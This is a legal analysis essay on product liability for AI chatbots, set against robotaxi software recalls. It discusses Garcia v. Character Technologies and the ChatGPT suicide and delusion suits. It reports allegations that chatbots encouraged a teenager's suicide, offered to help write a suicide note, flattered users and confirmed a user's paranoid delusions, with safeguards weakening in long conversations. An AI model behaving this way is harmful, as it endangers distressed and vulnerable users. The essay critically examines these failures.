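*Wheels* also limits how far a plaintiff can rely on scale to show that misuse was foreseeable. Leventhal wrote that GM could not reasonably foresee a truck loaded to 12,000 pounds, even though a handful of the more than 300,000 trucks probably would carry that much. A year earlier, in *Reyes*, Judge Wisdom had called a vaccine's injuries foreseeable because they were statistically predictable, but Leventhal treated misuse as foreseeable only if it fell within the range of use a manufacturer should expect. A chatbot company could cite this passage when users work hard to defeat its safeguards,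 since a few such people among millions do not make the behavior ordinary. The passage would help much less when a distressed user simply types what he feels.

### The number of products sold

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates most household products, addresses the number sold more explicitly. Part 1115 of its rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), separates two questions that *Wheels* treats as one.

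The first question is whether the product has a defect. Section 1115.4 covers design defects as well as manufacturing defects. The Commission considers how useful and necessary the product is, what kind of injury it could cause, who is exposed to it, how obvious the danger is, whether the warnings are adequate, and whether the maker could foresee misuse.

The second question is whether the defect creates a "substantial product hazard", which allows the Commission to order corrective action. The answer depends on the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products distributed and the severity of the risk. Under section 1115.12, even one defective product can be enough if the injury would be serious or is likely, but a few defective products that pose little risk of injury usually are not. Companies must report a possible hazard before they are certain it exists.

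The number sold matters mainly to the second question. Selling a million more units makes a heater's fault more urgent, but it does not make a kitchen knife defective. A chatbot company could accept that its scale is enormous and still argue that its model has no defect. Its opponents would then have to show that the failure rate was too high for a product of that kind, or that the company could have lowered it.

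### One collision and 950 defective cars

On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit the pedestrian, then stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and directed the car to pull over. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet as it did so, according to NBC Bay Area.

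Cruise filed a recall the next month. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists 950 affected units and an estimated defect rate of 100%. The company had spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to find how often the same thing could happen again. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

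Both figures can be right, because every car had the faulty software but the fault would appear on almost no trips. Every copy of a chatbot likewise carries the same small risk.

Even one such collision per 10 million miles adds up across a fleet. If each of the 950 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 47.5 million miles, and Cruise should have expected roughly between one such collision every two years and five a year. A fleet ten times as large would have had between five and 48 a year.

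Cruise developed an update that would have kept the car still on October 2. It called the recall voluntary and said it was made "in an abundance of caution", so no court decided whether one collision was a significant number of failures. California's withdrawal of Cruise's driverless permits is also an imperfect guide to how regulators judged the software, because it was partly a response to what the company had disclosed about the collision.

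### Waymo's school buses

Waymo recalled its driving software in December 2025 because its cars kept passing stopped school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August had changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

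Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The useful figure is the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally, which Waymo did not give in its report. The rate per mile was tiny, since Waymo had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*), but hardly any of those miles included a stopped school bus.

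Waymo filed more recalls in 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded roads, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers freeway construction zones. In November, Waymo filed two more on the same day, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The count of lane closures in the last row comes from *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

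| Recall | What the software did | Known events | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | Pulled over with a person under the car | 1 collision | 950 |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | 12 citations | 3,067 |
| Waymo, May 2026 | Slowed for a flooded road but did not stop | 1, with nobody in the car | 3,791 |
| Waymo, July 2026 | Drove into freeway construction zones | 13 listed | 3,871 |
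| Waymo, November 2026 (two recalls) | Entered closed freeway lanes; mishandled an officer's signals | At least 11 lane entries; 1 collision | 4,488 |

Companies filed all of these themselves, so the table shows what they were willing to call a defect. A court might have required more. Even so, the numbers are very small. GM had fought an order based on hundreds of broken wheels, whereas Waymo recalled its whole fleet over one empty car in a flood.

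### What a software recall does

The cost of the remedy is one reason for the difference. GM had offered free replacement wheels for about 50,000 trucks with campers or other special bodies. By May 1974, it had replaced 66,270 wheels, about a third of those on the trucks. Owners have to hear about such an offer and bring in the truck, and many never do. A Senate committee found that 75% of owners responded to recalls when the manufacturer paid, compared with 7.6% in one case where GM would not pay.

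Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely. It sent the school bus fix to all 3,067 vehicles in 12 days, finishing more than three weeks before it filed the recall. The cars never left service, and the recall was mostly a public record of a repair already made. Engineers write and test such a fix once, and sending it to 30,000 cars costs little more than sending it to 3,000, but the number of injuries it could prevent grows with the fleet. A large fleet therefore makes it harder to argue that the fix wasn't worth making. The exception is a fix that slows every trip, because the total delay also grows with the fleet.

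Remote updates spread mistakes as efficiently as they spread fixes. A bad batch of steel would have affected some of GM's wheels, but Waymo's August release introduced the school bus problem into every car that received it.

An update may also fail to fix the problem. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations and complained that five came after Waymo had assured it on November 5 that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix, since Waymo did not finish updating them until November 17. That cannot explain the incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, which the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy because most of the incidents it had identified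 came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding that the remedy failed, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no school bus citations since March.

The freeway fixes were less effective. Waymo had updated every driverless car by June 29, 2026, but its cars drove into closed lanes at least eight more times between October 1 and November 6. It changed the software again, and within days three more cars drove into closed lanes.

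Rare failures make it hard to know whether a repair has worked. If a failure happens once in 10 million miles, the fleet has to drive about 30 million miles without one before its engineers can be 95% confident that the rate has fallen. At the other end of Cruise's estimate, once in 100 million miles, it would take about 300 million. Simulations can shorten the wait, but only if they reproduce the situations that caused the failure. A chatbot company has an advantage here because it can rerun a dangerous conversation thousands of times at little cost, without waiting for an event such as a flood to happen again.

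### Safer than a human driver

Waymo's defenders object that it makes no sense to call a fleet defective if it drives better than people. The company claims 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer serious ones, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. If that is right, a regulator who publicizes a dozen school bus violations might do more harm than the violations did, by frightening passengers back into ordinary cars and so causing more injuries.

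Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people over some number of miles and the robotaxis injure 21, one of them because of a flaw that an update could remove. A regulator can agree with the objector that the robotaxis are far safer and still want the update, because it would prevent one more injury. The comparison with human drivers bears on whether to allow the fleet on the road. A recall is about whether to fix the fleet, and its average safety doesn't excuse a failure that the company can fix without giving up the benefits.

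Waymo has in effect accepted this. Before its safety board decided on the school bus recall, Waymo reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and it still recalled the software. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, said that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

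The history of the 1966 act also supports the regulator. On the first day of Senate hearings, Senator Abraham Ribicoff said that carmakers shared responsibility for safety because "a human being is never going to be perfect". Congress treated human error as a reason to demand safer vehicles, so it would be odd to use it to excuse faulty ones. Waymo might reply that under *Wheels* courts consider the failure rates of comparable components, and that its software should be compared with the human driver it replaces. But Leventhal was comparing wheels with other wheels, so the closest equivalent here is other driving software.

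The objection is stronger when no fix is ready and the regulator has to take the vehicles off the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrections, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips elsewhere too, and was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It had reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. If its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. Waymo's overall crash figures can't show whether it does, because they mix freeways with city streets. They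 are also little help in measuring the risk to road workers, whom a car in a closed lane endangers whether or not its passengers are safer than they would be in a taxi.

A chatbot company can similarly argue that its product gives distressed people better answers than they would get from a friend, or if they had nobody to ask. The recalls suggest that the better comparison is with the same chatbot after a feasible fix. But a car that waits behind a school bus loses only a few seconds, and the law defines exactly when it may go, whereas a chatbot that interrupts more conversations will turn away some people it would have helped. Its maker therefore has a better argument than Waymo had for leaving some failures unfixed.

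## Garcia v. Character Technologies: which parts of a chatbot can be defective

Unlike the maker of a truck wheel or a robotaxi, a chatbot's maker can argue that it isn't selling a product, because a chatbot supplies mostly words, and American courts have long refused to treat words as products. In 2025, in a case over the death of a 14-year-old boy, a federal judge in Florida held that a chatbot app is a product in some respects and not in others.

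### Sewell Setzer's death and his mother's complaint

Users of the Character.AI app talk with chatbots that play characters, from film heroes to therapists. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded its maker, Character Technologies, in 2021. Sewell Setzer III of Orlando began using the app in April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and the conversations became romantic and sexual. He withdrew to his bedroom, quit the school basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. On February 28, 2024, Sewell told the Daenerys Targaryen character that he could come home to her right then, and the chatbot replied by urging him to do so. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

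His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024) gives this history and describes an earlier conversation in which the same character asked Sewell whether he had a plan for suicide. In its account, when he said he wasn't sure it would work, the chatbot replied that this was no reason not to go through with it. The complaint alleges that the app was defective in design and that the company failed to warn parents and children and was negligent.

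### What the judge decided

The defendants moved to dismiss an amended complaint. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida denied most of their requests in her *Order* (2025), filed on May 21. At that stage she had to accept Garcia's allegations as true, so she decided only whether any defendant could be liable if Garcia later proved them.

The only claim that failed on its merits was for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Florida that claim typically requires offensive physical contact, and the defendant must have aimed the conduct at the plaintiff or committed it in her presence. The claims for strict liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment survived. Conway also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google supplied the computing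 power to run it, which could make Google liable as the maker of a component.

For the negligence claim, Conway had to find that the company owed Sewell a duty of care. Florida law imposes that duty on anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk" to others, if they can control that risk. She held that releasing the app could have created such a risk. The company did not need to foresee what would happen to Sewell in particular, just as Wyeth did not need to know which child would get polio.

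Strict liability was harder because it applies only to products. Section 402A, which Florida follows, gives tangible examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts elsewhere had refused to treat ideas, words or images as products, including in a suit by a mother who blamed a video game for inspiring the player who stabbed her son. But in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver, a Florida trial court had held that the ride-hailing app was a product. That plaintiff blamed the app for distracting the driver, not for any idea in it.

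Conway reasoned as the Lyft court had. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of design were the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Garcia had also complained about what the characters said about sex and suicide, which Conway treated as content.

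She then connected the two, saying that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That reasoning favors plaintiffs. Almost any harmful reply is possible only because of some design choice, so the exclusion of ideas and expressions would have little effect if a court took her sentence literally.

### From a mushroom guide to endless scrolling

The best-known case on whether words can be products is Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 1991. Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat. The court held that the ideas and expression in the book were not a product, because strict liability for them could deter people from sharing ideas. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had called products because pilots use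 a chart much as they use a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for. Conway did not cite Winter, but the game cases she cited rest on the same distinction.

Suits against social media companies led judges to apply the distinction to software. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees a large group of these cases in Los Angeles, rejected strict product liability claims in October 2023 but allowed negligence claims. The next month, a federal judge handling similar cases allowed product liability claims over particular features of the platforms.

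In one of Kuhl's cases, a young woman known as K.G.M. said that Instagram and YouTube had drawn her into compulsive use from the age of six. Meta, which owns Instagram, argued that any harm came from the videos and posts she saw. K.G.M. testified that "infinite scroll", which keeps loading new posts as the user moves down the page, itself harmed her. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Kuhl refused to end the case before trial and held that a jury should decide whether the features or the posts had caused the harm.

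In March 2026, the jury found that Meta was negligent in "the design or operation of Instagram", that it negligently failed to warn of a danger to minors, and that each failure was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. (Los Angeles Superior Court, *Verdict Form — Meta*, 2026). The court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) has the same seven questions and answers. Neither form included a question on strict liability, so the jury did not decide whether the platforms were products or whether they were defective under either *Barker* test.

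K.G.M. won $3 million in compensation, of which Meta owed 70%, and $3 million in punitive damages, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). Kuhl declined to overturn the verdict in June. Meta and YouTube have both appealed, ABC News reports in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

The verdict shows that a plaintiff can win a lawsuit over software without establishing that it is a product, but the plaintiff must then prove that the company was careless.

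### Defects in every session and defects in some replies

K.G.M.'s lawyers had an advantage because infinite scroll works the same way every time somebody opens Instagram. Some of the defects Garcia alleged were just as constant, but others appeared only in some of the chatbot's replies.

| Alleged defect | Where it appears | Safer design that Garcia proposed |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | Every account | Adults only, or a compulsory subscription fee |
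| No way to exclude indecent content | Option missing from every account; indecent replies in some conversations | Protective default settings for young users |
| Typing dots and a screen like a messaging app's | Every conversation | Removing human-like features |
| Saying "uhm", or claiming to be a real person | Some replies | Removing human-like features |
| Encouraging suicide | Some replies, at an unknown rate | Nothing specific in the design claim |

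The missing age check was the easiest defect to plead. In June 2024, a tester for Garcia opened an account after giving an age of 13, so Garcia could show the problem without statistics or a transcript. The company could not argue that Sewell had been unlucky, because the check was missing for every child. The safer design was also easy to describe, and app stores had already raised the app's age rating from 12 to 17 by August 2024. Garcia would still have had to prove that a check would have kept Sewell out. He once used his mother's computer to set up a new account after his parents took his phone, so a check that relied on users' honesty might not have worked.

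Garcia's argument about age checks also applies only when the user was a minor, so it would not have helped the family of a 30-year-old who received the same replies and died.

The app's lack of a setting to control indecent content is constant, and anyone can verify it. The effect of adding one would be partly random, because the setting would rely on a filter, and filters miss things. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful replies and a user would otherwise receive 20 of them. If its errors are independent, the chance that it blocks all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Even though the filter would remove most of the harmful replies, the company could still argue that this user would have seen some anyway.

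Proving causation is even harder with a weaker safeguard, because a plaintiff generally has to show that the safer design would more likely than not have prevented the injury. A safeguard that would prevent 40% of suicides linked to a chatbot would plainly be worth having, but without further evidence about the individual case, no family could meet this standard, because there would be a 60% chance that the safeguard would not have prevented the death. An age check that reliably excludes children avoids this difficulty.

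Human-like personas are also a mixture of deliberate design and model output. The company made the app display three moving dots before each reply, as if a person were typing, but the claims to be human came from the model. Garcia alleged that "many if not most" characters insisted they were real when a user asked, even though the app carried a disclaimer that they were not. At that rate, her lawyers could have demonstrated the problem with a few dozen conversations. The company's best defense would have been that the personas were useful, since people who want to talk with Daenerys Targaryen presumably want her to sound like a person. Garcia argued that these features added nothing a user needed and served to keep children on the app.

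The chatbot's encouragement of suicide was the most serious defect and the hardest to plead as a design defect. Garcia listed seven reasonable alternative designs, including warnings and parental controls, but none would directly change how often the model encouraged suicide. She asked for filters on users' messages and the model's replies, but as part of the remedy for unjust enrichment. To plead the replies themselves as the defect, her lawyers would have needed to know how often such replies occurred and how much a better model or filter could have reduced them, and the company held nearly all of that evidence.

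A plaintiff can avoid this problem by suing over the missing safeguard. If an app has nothing that detects a suicidal user and interrupts the conversation, the safeguard is missing from every session, even though the harm is rare. The argument works best against a company that did little. Once a company has installed a detector that usually works, the plaintiff has to argue that it fails too often, which makes the failure rate central again.

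However, a flaw is not a design defect just because it is present in every copy. Every copy of the mushroom encyclopedia contained the same text, but the injured readers lost because their complaint was about what the text said.

### When the harmful words are the product's own

Design and content are fairly easy to separate on Instagram, because Meta builds the scrolling feed and other people make the posts. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that the court in the K.G.M. trial repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. The same instruction would make little sense in a trial about Sewell's death. Jurors would hear about the typing dots and the missing age check, but would have to disregard the replies about suicide, which are the main reason to think the app was dangerous.

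A chatbot's words also result from the company's design choices. If the model too often agrees with suicidal users that life is hopeless, that tendency is part of its design, just as a tendency to pull left is part of a car's design. But users encounter the tendency only in what the chatbot says, and under Conway's rule, a claim about what the chatbot says may fall outside product liability.

Winter can support either side here. The company would compare its chatbot to the mushroom guide, since a reader of either one takes in words and decides what to do. The family would prefer the aeronautical chart or the faulty software. Character.AI was supposed to play a companion suitable for a 12-year-old, and a companion that encourages suicide has failed at what it was designed to do. The family has the better comparison. No author wrote the reply to express a view, and the company could have changed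 the model to make such replies rarer without suppressing any author's book. (Google later argued in Gavalas that outputs that change from one conversation to the next cannot be a defect at all.)

The software comparison also has a problem, because people use chatbots to discuss ideas. If a model gives a bleak but thoughtful answer about assisted dying, a judge who calls the answer a malfunction is judging the opinion in it. Courts could limit the rule to replies that push a person who appears to be in danger toward self-harm, but they would then be defining the defect by the content of the reply, which Conway's distinction was meant to avoid.

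### Free speech and Section 230

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit because users have a right to receive the characters' speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer seller had done for young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech. The defendants had compared their characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech, but had not explained how the two were alike. Conway also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 case whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI tool decides which social media posts to remove.

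Garcia had argued that protecting the output would extend free speech to an "unpredictable, non-determinative system" whose makers cannot control what it produces, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. This argument was risky for her because, if nobody can control the outputs, the company can say that no design would have prevented the fatal one. Her argument is consistent with her claim that the design was defective only if control means control over how often the model produces dangerous sentences. The company influences that rate, even though it does not choose each sentence.

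The company sought permission for an immediate appeal. FIRE, a free-speech organization, supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) and warned that delay would chill expression. FIRE also called Conway's analysis cursory. That criticism is partly fair, because Barrett was writing about software that removes posts, and a reader can get an idea from a sentence whether or not a person wrote it.

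Even if the output is speech, Garcia's case would not necessarily fail. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, so free speech protection does not rule out every age check. Words urging suicide are not always protected either. In 2019 Massachusetts's highest court upheld a young woman's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to go through with his suicide.

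The other obvious defense was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provides. Conway did not discuss it, but Garcia had already answered it in her first complaint. Users who create a character can write its greeting and description, but the company's model generates everything the character says after that, so the company provides the information itself. The company might reply that users' descriptions and messages shape the output, and that the model learned from other people's writing. Neither point seems strong, since the user who created Daenerys did not write what the character told Sewell, and nor did anyone whose writing was in the training data.

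Protection under Section 230 depends on who supplied the words, while protection under Winter depends on whether words caused the harm. For Instagram, separating features from posts can settle both questions. A chatbot company produces the words itself, which weakens its position under Section 230, but it can still invoke Winter because its output is words.

### Settlement and bankruptcy

Garcia, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026)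 found no admission of liability in the filings.

So no court decided whether Character.AI was defective. Conway ruled only on Garcia's allegations, and her ruling does not bind other judges. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early victories might give plaintiffs false hope. They can also lead to settlements, because a company that loses a motion to dismiss faces the cost of handing over its internal records and the risk of a jury trial.

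Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debts and planned to auction its assets, starting from a $20 million bid by Disney.

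A bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. Injured people, including those still owed settlement money, then usually have to claim a share of what remains after lenders with collateral have taken theirs. A sale at Disney's opening price would bring in less than 40 cents for each dollar of debt, before counting the costs of the bankruptcy and any new injury claims. The halt does not ordinarily cover other defendants, so Conway's decision to keep Google in the case may be the most valuable part of her ruling for a family with a new claim.

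## The ChatGPT death and delusion cases: known failure rates and a large user base

Megan Garcia's lawyers could not say how often Character.AI's chatbots encouraged suicide. The families suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have more data, because OpenAI has published estimates of how many of its users are at risk and how well its models score on tests of responding to them. But those figures don't include the number of dangerous replies or injuries.

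### Adam Raine's conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Within months he was telling it about his anxiety, and then about suicide. He died on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August.

The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, quotes many of the conversations. When Adam wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep the sign hidden. It also offered to help him write a suicide note. On his last night, it told him it knew what he was asking, and it kept answering practical questions.

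The Raines allege repeated failures rather than one rare bad answer. By their count, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and no safeguard ended a conversation. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) makes almost the same claim about Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man who survived a period of delusions, and adds that OpenAI knew ChatGPT would cause "some users" depression and psychosis. If that is true, OpenAI, like the polio vaccine's maker, could foresee injuries without knowing who would suffer them.

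The Raines allege that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had three main defects: its instructions conflicted, it had no automatic way to end conversations about self-harm, and some of its features encouraged dependence. Those features included a memory for personal details and a tendency to agree and flatter, which engineers call sycophancy. The Raines argue that the design fails both of California's tests.

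The claim about instructions is based on OpenAI's own rules. Its 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse inappropriate content, including content that promotes self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, which instructed the model to let distressed users feel heard, to give them crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care.

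The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the Raines take it to be. A boy who writes that he feels hopeless is doing none of those things. The later rules still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, so OpenAI can say that its design forbade the worst replies Adam received. The family's better argument is that the rules worked badly together, because a model instructed to stay in the conversation had many more chances to break the rule against encouragement.

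### Refusing, ending or escalating

Garcia's design claim included no direct remedy for replies about suicide. The Raines propose that OpenAI could restore outright refusals, end dangerous conversations automatically, notify parents, or send the user to human help. To show that this was feasible, they point out that ChatGPT declines to reproduce the full text of a copyrighted book, so OpenAI knew how to build a firm refusal.

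Most of these designs are rules and monitors that surround the model, which helps the family answer an objection in National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The article quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses one word over another. It suggests that the usual arguments about alternative designs may fit such systems poorly. But engineers don't need to understand the model's weights to add a monitor that ends a conversation.

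The harder problem is that a monitor could often stop the wrong people. According to the Raines, OpenAI claims in its documentation that its self-harm detector is up to 99.8% accurate. If this means that the detector wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless messages, it would raise about two million false alarms in a billion messages. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, or 500,000 in a billion. About four flags in five would therefore be false, so ending every conversation at the first flag would be a bad design.

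Adam's messages, however, drew 377 flags. At the same error rate, a harmless user who sent 10,000 messages would draw only about 20. A rule that responded to repeated flags could therefore have caught Adam's case while interrupting few other people. It might still interrupt a novelist writing about suicide, because her subject would repeatedly cause false alarms. A rule that checked only the latest message would have missed the photograph Adam sent on his last night, which the detector scored at 0% risk.

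Ending the conversation may also not be the safest response. A person in crisis may feel abandoned, and OpenAI may have told the model not to quit for that reason. The Raines allege that the purpose was to keep people using the app. The clinicians whose advice they cite recommended a milder step than ending the conversation, in which ChatGPT would respond to any suicidal statement by saying that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, and by giving the number of a crisis line. Under *Barker*'s second test, OpenAI would have to prove that the benefits of its approach outweighed the risks.

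### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI answered the complaint on November 25, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of his chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the family had quoted the chats selectively. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal. In December, it reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

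The referrals are good evidence that the safeguards often worked, but weaker evidence that they worked well enough. If ChatGPT had made exactly 100 referrals, each in reply to a different flagged message, 277 flagged messages would have received none. A referral is also not much use if ChatGPT then gives practical help with a suicide plan. The referrals also suggest that the software detected the danger many times, which makes it harder for OpenAI to explain why it had nothing stronger in place.

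OpenAI's second argument is that Adam misused ChatGPT. The filing, as quoted by PC Gamer, blames his "unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, whose terms forbid using it for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also says that Adam disguised his intentions to get past the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

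A company cannot make a use unforeseeable by forbidding it. GM put a maximum weight on a plate in each truck, and the D.C. Circuit still expected it to foresee some overloading. OpenAI had written instructions for what its model should do when users talk about suicide, so it expected such conversations. The point about disguise is stronger, because a request presented as research or fiction is harder to catch. But it would not apply to Adam's last night, because in the exchange the Raines quote, he stated his purpose and ChatGPT thanked him for being honest about it.

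OpenAI's third argument, about causation, is that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also cites his statements about repeatedly reaching out to people he trusted. The family can hardly dispute his history of suicidal thoughts, since their own complaint quotes him as saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. In California, though, they have to prove only that the defect was a substantial factor in his death, and a death can have several such factors. Adam's history makes it more likely that he would have died anyway, but he was also the kind of user the safeguards were meant to protect. On causation, a jury will learn more from his last weeks of messages than from any failure rate for ChatGPT as a whole.

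### The coordinated cases and Lyons v. OpenAI

Other families and survivors sued in November 2025. San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, grouped twelve California cases as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). Lawyers had first asked the court to coordinate eight cases, all involving GPT-4o. Five were about deaths and three about people who survived delusions. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it.

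Judge Stephen Murphy put every case on hold until a coordinating judge took over, and in the meantime he barred further argument over whether the complaints were legally sufficient. That delayed any ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software-based service" in its filings, as National Law Review points out.

The group was still growing in October 2026, when Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, which it expected to join the group. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints against the company in two days, including eight from state attorneys general. One of the private suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who, according to Tech Justice Law, had no history of mental health problems. OpenAI's argument about earlier risk factors would not work in his case, so even after a common ruling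 on the design, each family would still have to prove causation separately.

Coordination should help the plaintiffs most with evidence. Their transcripts can show how ChatGPT fails but not how often, because people sue only after someone notices that something went wrong. The Raines learned of Adam's conversations only by searching his devices after he died. OpenAI holds the records of everyone else's conversations, and a single request for a properly drawn sample could now serve every case.

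Lyons v. OpenAI is proceeding separately in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg of Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate, which Emily Lyons administers, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed for months his delusion that his mother and others were plotting against him. The executor of his mother's estate had already sued in state court, and that case is part of JCCP 5431. In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Lyons suit because it overlapped with the state case, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2026). Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13.

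The judge ruled only on whether the two cases could run in parallel, not on whether GPT-4o was defective. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he distinguished between a chatbot that encourages a user to harm himself and one that encourages him to harm others, and noted that OpenAI might have known about one risk and not the other. The distinction also applies to failure rates, because a chatbot has separate rates for suicide, delusions and violence, and a low rate for one is weak evidence that the others are low.

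### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". OpenAI explained that ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline number when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks its rules.

A likely reason is that a long conversation includes hundreds of the model's own warm and agreeable replies, which make another such reply more probable. Safety training may also include fewer examples of conversations that last for weeks.

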